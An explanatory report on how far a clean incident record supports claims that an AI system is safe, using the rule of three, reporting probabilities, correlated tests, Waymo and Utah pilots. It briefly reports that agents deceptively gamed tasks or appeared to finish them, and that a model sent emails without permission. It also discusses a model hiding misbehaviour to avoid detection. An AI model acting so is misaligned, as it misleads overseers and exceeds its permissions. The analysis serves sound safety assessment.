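# Inferring AI safety from an absence of reported incidents

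## What a clean safety record is and when it counts as evidence

A clean safety record is a period of use with no known incidents of a specified kind. People treat such records as evidence of safety in most fields where accidents are rare. For example, an insurer charges a driver less after ten years without a claim, and an airline points to its decades without a crash. People now often make the same inference about artificial intelligence. When months pass after a system's release and nothing serious comes to light, the company or its regulator becomes more confident that the system is safe.

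A clean safety record is sometimes good evidence that an AI system is safe. How strong the evidence is depends on facts the record doesn't contain, chiefly how often something could have gone wrong and how likely anyone was to notice and report it.

### Who argues this way

Some AI developers treat a clean safety record as evidence of safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, might have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning aims of its own, pursued consistently across many situations, that could lead it to commit serious sabotage. Part of Anthropic's answer rests on its experience with earlier models, which customers and staff had used widely, sometimes in high-stakes work. If any of those models had been pursuing such goals, the company would likely have expected to see warning signs, and it had seen none.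 Anthropic inferred that its way of training tends to produce models without such goals, and that Opus 4.6, which closely resembled its predecessor, very probably lacked them too. This was one of several arguments, and Anthropic did not think any one of them was sufficient.

Outside reviewers also treat a lack of incidents as evidence. The evaluation group METR wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. METR later examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists "noteworthy absence of evidence" among the inputs to that assessment, along with benchmarks and information from the companies.

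The clearest case from a regulator comes from Utah, where the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive licensing rules so that companies can try out AI in regulated work. In one trial, software from the company Doctronic handles renewals of existing prescriptions. About three months in, the office stated on its page for the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that "no serious safety incidents have been reported" to it by Doctronic or the public. It also warned that the pilot was too new for firm conclusions about overall performance.

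In that pilot, a good safety record leads to less oversight. Eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, and officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In Phase One, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" there before moving to Phase Two, in which the physician reviews each renewal soon after the software issues it. If the system still looks safe, Phase Three leaves only random checks. Since the state relaxes oversight based on what it has seen so far, it is important to know what problems it could have detected.

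### The terms

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm or takes a seriously unauthorised action. For example, an AI assistant that reads and answers a person's email might send a customer a discount offer that its owner never approved. Anthropic saw similar behaviour in testing, where Opus 4.6 in rare instances sent emails without permission in order to finish a task. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of a safeguard or luck. For example, the owner might delete the same offer at the confirmation screen, or the assistant might send it to an address that no longer exists.

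An *exposure* is an occasion on which the incident could have happened. For the risk of an unapproved offer, each session in which the assistant has permission to send mail is one exposure, and sessions in which it can only read mail don't count. The number of exposures is n. The *incident rate*, r, is the true number of incidents per exposure, including any that nobody noticed. If there are two unapproved offers in 10,000 exposures, r is 0.0002.

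People can't observe r directly because they see only the incidents that are recorded. The *reporting probability*, q, is the chance that an incident appears in the record someone is citing. For the email assistant, the owner has to find the message, realise that the assistant sent it and not a colleague, and complain. Then the developer has to file the complaint as an incident. If one incident in ten reaches the record, q is 0.1.

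The value of q can change during a single deployment. In a second Utah pilot, a system from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves each prescription in advance for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician reviews a sample once a week. A physician would almost certainly notice a bad prescription in the first stage, but in the last stage it may be discovered only if it is in the sample or the patient complains. A thousand prescriptions without a known error are therefore weaker evidence of safety in the last stage than in the first.

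For the email assistant, a *clean record* might be six months in which the developer knows of no unapproved message. The definition says "of a stated kind" because calling a record "clean" without naming the kind of incident can mislead. METR found that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR was not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. The same agents thus had a clean record for power-seeking and a poor one for cheating.

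### No incident, none detected, none reported

"Nothing has gone wrong" can stand for three statements:

- No incident happened.
- Nobody detected an incident.
- Nobody reported an incident to the keeper of the record.

False alarms aside, an incident must happen before anyone can detect it, and someone must detect it before anyone can report it. But incidents can happen without being detected, and detected incidents can go unreported, so an absence of reports doesn't show that nothing happened. Safety judgments depend on what happened, while the available evidence is nearly always about what was detected or reported.

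The Utah office worded its update carefully, as a statement about reports. Imagine a patient whose blood-pressure drug the software renewed although she had started another medicine that interacts with it. She feels dizzy for a month and blames the heat. That is an incident which nobody detected. Or her own doctor works out the cause, changes the drug and tells no one in state government, in which case somebody detected the incident and nobody reported it. The office's sentence would remain true in both cases. (Phase One makes such a renewal less likely, because a physician has to approve it, but the physician may not know about the other medicine either.)

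Anthropic's argument from earlier models is that it looked for warning signs and saw none. That is stronger evidence than an absence of complaints, provided its checks were good. When the company made a similar argument in August, the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubted that they were, because Anthropic had overlooked hacks of real websites during its own testing until it carried out a retrospective review. METR's "not aware" rests on mixed evidence, because METR drew its incidents from public documents, what companies told it privately, and cheating it caught in its own tests. METR can vouch for detection in its own tests, but for events inside a company it depends partly on what the company chose to tell it.

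Somebody also has to decide which events count as "serious". In the Doctronic pilot, the company itself analysed the cases in which its software and the supervising clinicians disagreed. Using a published scale of medical risk, it rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate". Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the early results also came from Doctronic's own physicians and a small sample. The state has since begun an independent review. This doesn't suggest that the ratings are wrong, but most of the safety record came from the party with the most to gain from a clean one.

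### When silence is evidence

Failing to find something is evidence that it does not exist, unless the search would have found nothing either way. The popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false if taken literally. Downey illustrates this with unicorns in *Absence of Evidence*. People have explored most of the world's land, so he puts the chance that they would have found unicorns, if there were any, at 99%. Finding none then has a probability of 1% if unicorns exist and 100% if they do not, which favours their absence by 100 to 1.

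The same reasoning applies to a safety record. Call the absence of any known incident "silence", and call a system "unsafe" if its incident rate r lies above the level an assessor would accept. Silence favours safety only as far as silence would be less likely if the system were unsafe. The measure of this is the *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = P(silence if the system is safe) ÷ P(silence if the system is unsafe)

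The assessor multiplies the prior odds that the system is safe by this ratio. Suppose a safe system would always produce no incident reports over the period, and an unsafe one would produce none 5% of the time. The ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 to 1. An assessor who began with even odds now has odds of 20 to 1 in favour of safety, so the chance that the system is unsafe has fallen from 50% to 1 in 21, just under 5%. An assessor who began with a 90% chance that the system is unsafe would still put that chance at about 31% after the same record.

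The result is very sensitive to how often an unsafe system would stay silent:

| Chance of silence if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Chance the system is unsafe, from an even start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 to 1 | 1% |
| 5% | 20 to 1 | 5% |
| 20% | 5 to 1 | 17% |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 50% |

If an unsafe system is even slightly more likely than a safe one to produce a known incident, the absence of reported incidents is at least weak evidence of safety. Its strength depends on how likely an unsafe system would be to produce a known incident, which is seldom measured. Anthropic gave a word instead of a number when it wrote that it would "likely" have seen warning signs. If "likely" means 95%, and a safe system would produce no incidents, then a clean record is 20 times as probable for a safe system as for an unsafe one. If it means 80%, the ratio is only 5 to 1, and an assessor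 who started from even odds is left with a one-in-six chance that something is wrong.

Poor reporting raises the figures in the left-hand column. Suppose the unsafe system has a 95% chance of causing one incident during the period and otherwise causes none. If every incident is reported, the probability of a clean record is 5%, as before. If only half are reported (q = 0.5), the record also stays clean in half of the cases where the incident happens, so the probability rises to 52.5%. The likelihood ratio drops from 20 to about 1.9, and a clean record lowers the chance that the system is unsafe only from 50% to 34%. The published statement, "no known incidents", is the same at either reporting rate.

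The *blind record*, at the bottom of the table, could never show the incident in question because q is zero. The absence of incidents in a blind record is therefore not evidence of safety, however long it lasts. An assessor often cannot tell whether a record is blind, so this report uses m for the probability that it is.

Anthropic acknowledged most of these limits. It said its argument works only because it had experience with a similarly trained model that was not dramatically less capable, "significant visibility" into how people used that model, and researchers actively looking for problems. It did not extend the argument to all future models. It also granted that a model might decide that getting caught was too risky, and so do nothing, or nothing that anyone would notice for many months. A clean record would not reveal such a model. Anthropic thought such behavior very unlikely for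 models at or below the frontier of early 2026, because it expected lesser failures to reveal the problem first. That argument is reasonable for models that are still bad at hiding things, but it weakens as models get better at it, and a longer clean record does not make it stronger.

### What an assessor asks, in order

An assessor first establishes what claim the record is meant to support and how many exposures it covers. In the Doctronic update, the claim concerns serious safety incidents, and the office says the record covers about three months. An assessor can't work out the number of exposures from that alone, because three months could include fifty renewals or fifty thousand. An incident that happens once in a thousand renewals would probably not show up among fifty, however good the reporting was.

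The next step is to estimate q, the share of incidents that someone would have noticed. In Phase One a physician reads every decision, so a plainly wrong recommendation has a good chance of being caught. If harm develops after an approved renewal, the office learns of it only if the company or a member of the public reports it. The two kinds of event therefore need separate estimates of q. These estimates come before any interpretation of the near misses, which are reported through the same channels, because a low count may mean either that little went wrong or that few people were recording problems.

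The assessor then examines the near misses, which matter a good deal in Phase One because physician review keeps the incident count low almost regardless of how good the software is. Fierce Healthcare reports that over the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time. So in six or seven of every hundred requests, the software recommended renewal and the physician did not agree. Not all of these are near misses, since some disagreements carry no risk to the patient, but they are better evidence of how the software would perform alone than the absence of serious incidents is.

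Last, the assessor asks what the record could not have included. Doctronic's software may not handle controlled substances, start new prescriptions or change a treatment, and it must pass complex cases to a physician. An outside team that tried to attack the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. The clean record therefore covers routine, physician-approved renewals, mostly for people who were not trying to trick the software. Phases Two and Three remove that prior approval, and the Phase One record contains no renewals issued without it.

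## How much a clean record proves if every incident is seen

If people notice and record every incident, the reporting probability q is 1, and a clean record is as informative as it can be. It can rule out high incident rates, and the more exposures it covers, the lower the rates it can rule out, but it can't show that an incident is impossible.

### The rule of three

If the incident rate is r, the chance that a single exposure passes without an incident is 1 − r. If the exposures are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances in another, the chance that all n pass without an incident is (1 − r)^n. This chance shrinks as r grows. The upper bound is the value of r at which it has shrunk to 5%:

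(1 − r)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r. So n × r is about 3, and

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, who often report that an operation has had no complications so far. They credited the formula to Hanley and presented it for groups of more than 30 patients. For 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the exact answer is 9.5%. The difference shrinks quickly as the number of patients grows.

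If an AI system has run for one million sessions without an incident, the upper bound is 3 per million. The same formula shows how likely such a record would be at other rates:

| True incident rate | Chance of one million clean sessions |
|---|---|
| 1 per 10 million | 90% |
| 1 per million | 37% |
| 3 per million | 5% |
| 10 per million | less than 0.01% |

A million sessions without an incident almost rule out an incident rate of 10 per million. They are only weak evidence on whether the rate is 1 per million or 1 per 10 million, because a clean record would be unsurprising at either rate. In the Utah prescription pilot, fifty clean renewals would put the upper bound on the incident rate at about 6%, and fifty thousand would lower it to 6 per 100,000.

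A 95% upper bound of 3 per million means that if the true rate were higher than that, a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 3 per million, because an assessor has to start from a prior to get a probability for the rate itself.

Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a medicine's trials and came to light only after it went on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance tells companies to assign such side effects to a frequency category using 3/n, and advises against using the reporting rate. Using 3/n can make a side effect look more common than it is. If none of 3,000 trial patients had it, the rule allows for a rate as high as 1 in 1,000, even if the true rate is 1 in a million.

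### How much exposure a strong claim needs

The rule also gives the length of record needed to support a claim. Showing that incidents happen less than once in a million exposures takes about three million exposures without an incident.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. Showing the same for injuries would take only about four million injury-free miles, because human drivers had a much higher rate of reported injuries, 77 per 100 million miles.

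These figures assume that nobody dies, which Kalra and Paddock did not expect over hundreds of millions of miles. They therefore also calculated how far the cars would have to drive for the company to measure their fatality rate, if it were about the same as that of human drivers. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the fleet of 100, and there would be about 96 deaths in that time. If the cars were safer, the measurement would take longer because deaths would be rarer.

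A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, asked why Kalra and Paddock assumed only 100 cars. The participant pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. They would cover 275 million miles in about five months. The arithmetic is right, and it matters for AI software, which can reach millions of users soon after release. But Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could show before it sold the cars, and gathering the evidence with 100,000 cars on public roads would expose the public to the risk in question. Strigini (2025), who has worked on software reliability for decades, defended the RAND calculation in the same discussion as straightforward statistics, provided that the system and the way people use it stay the same.

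Strigini had made a more general version of the argument long before, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). The paper considered requirements such as the one for civil aircraft, which allowed fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. How long would a system have to run without failing before an observer could believe that it met this standard?

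For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another t hours without one. More generally, its chance of surviving a further s hours is t ÷ (t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another million is only about 0.1%. To conclude that a system has an even chance of lasting another billion hours, the observer would need to have watched it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

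Littlewood and Strigini cited data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Any one of these faults hardly matters, but a system can contain many of them, and testers are unlikely to find them by waiting for errors.

Computing has since become much cheaper, and developers can now run enormous numbers of tests in simulation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that this had eased the old limit. They argued that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the program that marks each result as right or wrong can be trusted. They also explained that their earlier paper had meant that each kind of evidence has a limit, which differs from one system to the next. They rejected the common reading that software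 can never be shown to fail less than once in 10,000 or 100,000 uses.

### Why the prior matters so much

In the Bayesian version of the calculation, the assessor starts with a prior distribution, the probability they assign to each possible rate r before seeing the record. They multiply each prior probability by (1 − r)^n, the chance of a clean record at that rate, and rescale the results to add up to 1. This moves most of the probability on high rates to low rates.

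A clean record does very little, however, to distinguish between rates well below 1/n. Suppose the assessor is unsure whether a system causes an incident once in ten million sessions or once in a hundred million. The chance of a million clean sessions is 90% at the first rate and 99% at the second. That gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 in favour of the safer rate, so the assessor's view of the two possibilities should stay nearly the same. A conclusion that the rate is one in a hundred million would therefore come almost entirely from the prior.

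Littlewood and Strigini showed that a short test without failures adds little to an observer's confidence that a system will run for much longer. They imagined a system that was required to have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but had been tested for only 1,000 hours. To conclude from a clean test that the system met the requirement, an observer in one example had to start with a 46% chance of it surviving a million hours, and in another with 49.9%.

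Choosing a prior meant to be neutral doesn't avoid the problem, because statisticians have several and they give different bounds. A uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly over all rates from 0 to 1, reproduces the rule of three almost exactly, so a million clean sessions give a bound of 3 per million. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and gives about 1.9 per million. The uniform prior isn't really neutral either, since before any driving it would put a 99% chance on a car killing someone more than once in every hundred miles.

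*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all available information in the prior, and warns that a cautious upper bound can backfire when people use it in later calculations. Suppose a hospital is choosing between a new AI system with no incidents in 10,000 uses and an old one with 100 incidents in a million. The upper bound on the new system's incident rate is 3 per 10,000, and the old system's measured rate is 1 per 10,000. If the hospital treats the bound as an estimate, it will choose the old system, even though the new system's record is mild evidence in its favour. At the old system's rate, 10,000 uses would pass without an incident only 37% of the time.

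### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors can say how probable they find every possible incident rate, but they may be able to defend a more limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the system meets its design goal". Many priors fit that statement, and they can lead to very different conclusions. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the least favourable of these priors to calculate a level of confidence. The assessor's confidence should be at least that high if the statement and the model of how failures occur are right.

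Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to the RAND problem. They assumed that a company aimed to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and that the assessor had some confidence before road testing that it had succeeded. The assessor then had to show, with 95% confidence, only that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

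For a record without deaths, the least favourable prior puts all its weight on two death rates. One is the company's goal, so if the cars met the goal, they only just met it. The other is just above the human rate, because among cars less safe than human drivers, those that are barely worse are the most likely to produce a clean record. The likelihood ratio is then the chance of a clean record at the goal divided by its chance at the human rate.

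An assessor who is 90% confident in the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the record has to supply a likelihood ratio of only 2.1. Over 69 million miles, cars at the goal have a 99% chance of causing no deaths and cars at the human rate have a 47% chance, which is enough. Zhao and colleagues gave 69 million miles for this case and 476 million for an assessor who starts with 10% confidence. The same calculation gives the middle row here:

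| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Likelihood ratio needed | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 69 million |
| 50% | 19 | 273 million |
| 10% | 171 | 476 million |

Under this method, therefore, someone who starts from even odds needs close to the RAND figure of 275 million miles. Someone with good reasons for confidence needs a quarter of that, and a sceptic needs nearly twice as much.

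The reasons must come from outside the record. Zhao and colleagues suggested that they might come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car when something goes wrong, because engineers can check simple software by conventional methods. The developer of an AI agent would likewise need a safeguard that it could test separately. Without independent reasons for the 90%, the assessor can't justify the saving of 200 million miles.

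In this example, no amount of clean driving would justify claiming that the cars are better than the design goal, because the assessor never expressed any belief about rates below it. The worst prior also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues showed that an assessor who finds the least favourable prior for judging whether the rate lies below a limit, then reuses it to estimate how many deaths to expect, can get an optimistic answer while trying to be careful.

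### Which exposures count

All these calculations depend on n, which is easy to inflate. Suppose the email assistant from earlier ran for a million sessions but had permission to send mail in only 20,000 of them. For the risk of an unapproved message, n is 20,000 and the upper bound is 1.5 per 10,000. A developer who used the full million would report a bound fifty times lower.

Permission may not be enough either. If the assistant sends unapproved messages only when it can't finish a task any other way, the relevant sessions are those in which it got stuck. Easy sessions can count towards the average rate in ordinary use, as long as the mix of easy and hard sessions stays the same, but they provide little evidence about the rate in hard ones. Littlewood and Strigini similarly noted that the reliability of conventional software depends on its setting, and that the same operating system can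 be much more reliable at one site than at another.

The calculations also assume one unchanged system, whereas AI developers update their models often.

### When exposures are not independent

The formula (1 − r)^n applies only if each exposure is an independent trial. Exposures to copies of one AI model are not independent, because the copies share the same weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and therefore the same flaws. If a certain kind of request makes one copy misbehave, it will probably make the others misbehave too.

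If a million sessions consist of 1,000 kinds of request, with 1,000 near-identical sessions of each kind, and the model either handles a kind correctly every time or fails every time, the record contains only 1,000 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3 per thousand, not 3 per million. Real sessions are less uniform, but the effective number of trials can't be determined from the session count alone.

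Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, worked out how a slight doubt that tests are independent affects a conservative assessment. Their model adds one quantity, the chance that a failure is directly followed by another. If this is higher than the overall failure rate, failures and successes both come in clusters. The assessor states how probable such clustering is, and the method again uses the least favourable prior.

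In one example, software that is certain to contain some faults passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, they can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 4.7 per 100,000 tests. If they allow a 0.35% chance that the test results are clustered, the bound rises to 1 in 10, about 2,000 times higher.

Longer testing doesn't solve this. In another of Salako and Zhao's examples, the assessor is 75% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises at first, then falls, eventually towards zero. It falls because even a good system is unlikely to pass a very long run of independent tests. One that fails once in 100,000 has less than a 0.01% chance of passing a million in a row. A worse system whose outcomes are completely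 clustered, so that it either always passes or always fails, is almost as likely to pass a million tests as to pass one. The longer the clean run, the more it favours the worse system as the explanation. In practice, outcomes could be clustered because all the test cases were easy, or because the program checking the results missed the failures.

These are worst cases. Salako and Zhao argued only that a clean run can't exclude complete clustering, not that assessors should believe in it. The decline also disappears if the assessor has some confidence that the software has no faults at all, since faultless software would never fail. Such confidence may be reasonable for a very simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant, but hardly for a large AI model. A few failures can even help, because if a system sometimes fails and then goes back to working, its outcomes are not completely clustered,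 and later successes count for more.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reports the same rise and fall for software that monitors a self-driving car and decides whether to intervene. The more confident the assessor initially was in independence, the longer the results agreed with the simple calculation.

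The main question in one study was how much detail a record needs. A monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger, and some records give only the total number of failures. The missing detail made no difference while that total was zero, but it could matter enormously after a single failure. In one case, an assessor who took the type of failure into account needed about ten trillion further clean decisions to recover the lost confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignored it. With weaker prior beliefs about the two types, the lost confidence could not be recovered. A developer who keeps only a count of incidents may therefore notice no problem until the first incident, when it is too late to collect the details of earlier exposures.

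### Waymo's crash record

Incident detection is closer to perfect for driverless taxis than for most AI systems. Operators know how far the taxis have driven, sensors record each trip, and the US road safety regulator requires companies to report crashes. The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project.

The early record of Google's self-driving cars was too short to show much. Kalra and Paddock reported that the cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and were in 11 crashes, two of them with injuries and none with a death. At the national fatality rate, human drivers would have had a 99% chance of covering that distance without a death. An outside comparison with human drivers suggested that the cars might have fewer crashes with only property damage, but it was inconclusive about injuries and deaths.

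By January 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles with no human driver. That year, Waymo's own researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, published a comparison with human driving in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, where the company operated. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

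This is much stronger evidence than a clean record of the same length, because human drivers have injury crashes often enough for a shortfall to stand out. At the national rates in the RAND report, human drivers would have caused about 44 reported injuries over 56.7 million miles, but only 0.6 deaths. Even a record with no deaths would therefore prove little about the death rate. The upper bound on that rate would be 5.3 per 100 million miles, about five times the human rate, and human drivers would have had a more than 50% chance of causing no deaths over the same distance.

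The comparison has other weaknesses. Waymo employees carried it out, although outsiders can check much of it against public crash reports. The human crash data come largely from police records, which are incomplete. Kalra and Paddock cited an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported, so researchers have to correct for the missing ones, and the size of Waymo's advantage depends partly on that correction. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment, so it is easier to beat than a sober driver in a new car. Waymo also changed its software over the period, so the 56.7 million miles cover a series of versions, and the newest had driven only some of those miles.

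## How many incidents never reach the record

Few companies can track an AI system as closely as Waymo tracks its taxis. For most systems, the reporting probability q may be far below 1, and a clean record then rules out much less than the rule of three suggests. If q might be zero, even an endless clean record can't rule out a high incident rate.

### Six filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. Suppose the email assistant from earlier offers a customer a 40% discount that its owner never approved. The table follows the offer through the funnel. The last column shows how many of 100 such incidents would be left if 80% of those reaching each filter passed it.

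| Filter | What has to happen | How the offer could drop out | Left of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | The customer pays the lower price and the owner never checks | 80 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | The owner assumes a colleague made the offer | 64 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | The owner deletes the messages | 51 |
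| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The owner honours the discount and tells nobody | 41 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | The complaint appears on a small forum that no editor reads | 33 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition of an incident | The editors decide that a lost discount is not harm | 26 |

Six filters that each work fairly well therefore lose about three quarters of the incidents. If only half of the incidents passed each filter, fewer than 2 in 100 would be left. The multiplication is exact as long as each percentage refers to the incidents that passed the earlier filters. A single bad filter is enough to keep most incidents out of the record. If 2% of owners realise that the assistant sent the message, q can't be higher than 2%, however good the other filters are.

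Some records have fewer filters than others. An incident can enter a developer's internal log without a database editor's approval, so the same kind of incident might have a q of 50% in that log and 1% in a public database. An estimate of q is only meaningful for a particular kind of incident and a particular record.

Mengesha and colleagues expect sudden, dramatic events to be the most likely to reach the record, especially if AI is obviously responsible and the victim speaks English and has the means to complain. One of their examples is a fatal driverless-car crash that a regulator investigates. Biased algorithms that come to light through lawsuits have a moderate chance of being recorded, and slow, diffuse harms have the lowest. For example, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country might penalise people in certain postcodes for years. No single applicant can afford to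 bring a claim, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern. This ranking is a judgement, not based on measured rates, but it fits the evidence from medicine described below.

### Correcting the upper bound

An exposure adds a report to the record only if an incident happens, which has probability r, and the incident then gets through the filters, which has probability q. The chance of a report is therefore r × q per exposure, and the chance that n independent exposures produce no report is (1 − rq)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving it in the same way as the rule of three gives r × q ≈ 3 ÷ n, so

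upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (n × q)

If q, the share of incidents that get reported, is 5%, a million sessions with no reported incidents provide only as much evidence as 50,000 sessions in which every incident would be reported. The upper bound on the incident rate is then 60 per million sessions instead of 3. At that rate, a million sessions would contain about 60 incidents and produce three reports on average, with a 5% chance of producing none.

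The developer would need 20 million clean sessions to bring the bound back to 3 per million. It could also improve reporting, since doubling q lowers the bound as much as doubling n. A better complaints form may be an easier way to strengthen a safety claim than another year of use.

The formula assumes that each incident has an independent chance of reaching the record. If one large customer accounts for most of the sessions and has signed a confidentiality agreement, all of its incidents may stay out of the record. A clean record is then more likely than the formula implies, and the true bound is higher.

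### Rare incidents or rare reports

Collecting reports for longer gives a more precise estimate of r × q, but it doesn't reveal r or q separately, because the number of reports depends only on their product. Over a million sessions, one would expect ten reports from an assistant that causes 10 incidents, all of them reported, and also from an assistant that causes 1,000 incidents, of which 1% are reported. Any given number of reports is as probable with the first assistant as with the second, so report counts alone can't favour one explanation over the other.

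Hospital managers have the same difficulty. In interviews for *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 study by the US health department's inspector general, 10 of 34 administrators said their incident data were sometimes hard to interpret. A rise in reports, for instance, could mean more patients were being harmed or staff had become better at reporting harm.

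Comparing two periods helps if q, the fraction of incidents that get reported, stays the same. If reports per session then double, the incident rate has doubled, whatever q is. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to totals for this reason. But there is no trend to measure if neither period has any reports, and q can change quickly, for example when users learn from a news story what to look for.

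The economist Charles Manski developed a way to draw conclusions from incomplete data without guessing what is missing. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) lists it among the methods researchers could apply to AI incident databases. The analyst works out the answer for every possibility the data leave open and reports the whole range. Suppose staff have reviewed 2,000 of 10,000 sessions and found no incidents. Anywhere from none to all of the other 8,000 sessions could have had an incident, so the share of all sessions with an incident is between 0 and 80%. Another year of reviewing one session in five would leave the range just as wide.

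To narrow the range, the analyst has to add assumptions and state them. If staff chose the 2,000 sessions at random, the rule of three applies and gives an upper bound of 0.15% for all sessions. If they chose the most suspicious sessions, it may be reasonable to assume that the rest are no worse, and the same bound holds. If they saw only the sessions of customers who had agreed to share their data, the analyst can't safely assume that the sample is representative or that the other sessions are no worse.

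For a record made up of reports, the equivalent assumption is a range for q. If an assessor can defend a q of between 5% and 50%, ten reports in a million sessions imply a rate of 20 to 200 incidents per million, leaving chance variation aside. With no reports, the range is zero to 60 per million. An assessor who can't defend any minimum for q can't put an upper bound on the rate.

### How much silence is worth

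The same reasoning shows how far a lack of reports should change an assessor's mind. Suppose a safe system would cause no incidents over some period and an unsafe one would cause three on average. The unsafe system would then produce 3q reports on average, and the chance that it produces none is e^(−3q), where e is about 2.718.

If every incident is reported (q = 1), the unsafe system has a 5% chance of leaving a clean record, so a clean record is 20 times as likely from a safe system as from the unsafe one. If only one incident in ten is reported (q = 0.1), that chance rises to 74%, and a clean record is only 1.35 times as likely from a safe system. An assessor who began with a 50% chance that the system is unsafe would then lower it only to 43%.

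If the assessor has no idea what q is and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance of silence is the average of e^(−3q) over that range:

(1 − e^(−3)) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.32

The likelihood ratio is then about 3 to 1. Using the average q of 0.5 would wrongly give 4.5 to 1, because it understates the probability of seeing no reports, which is much higher when q is low.

Not knowing q also makes longer records less valuable. Over a period ten times as long, the unsafe system would cause 30 incidents on average. If every incident were reported, a clean record would favour safety by about ten trillion to 1, but if q is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the ratio is only 30 to 1.

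### The limit set by a blind record

In that last case the ratio keeps growing as the record gets longer, because the assessor gave no real weight to a q of exactly zero. Often some weight is justified. Perhaps victims have no way of recognising the harm, or the company never set up a channel for reports. With m as the probability that the record is blind, let s be the chance that an unsafe system leaves a clean record when the record isn't blind. Then

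P(silence if the system is unsafe) = m × 1 + (1 − m) × s

Since s can't be less than zero, this probability can't be less than m. The probability of silence from a safe system can't be more than 1. Dividing the second by the first gives

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 ÷ m

No amount of use without a reported incident can raise the likelihood ratio above this limit. The next table shows how the ratio grows with the number of incidents an unsafe system would have caused, assuming that a record that isn't blind captures every incident.

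| Chance that the record is blind (m) | 3 incidents expected | 6 expected | 12 expected | Limit |
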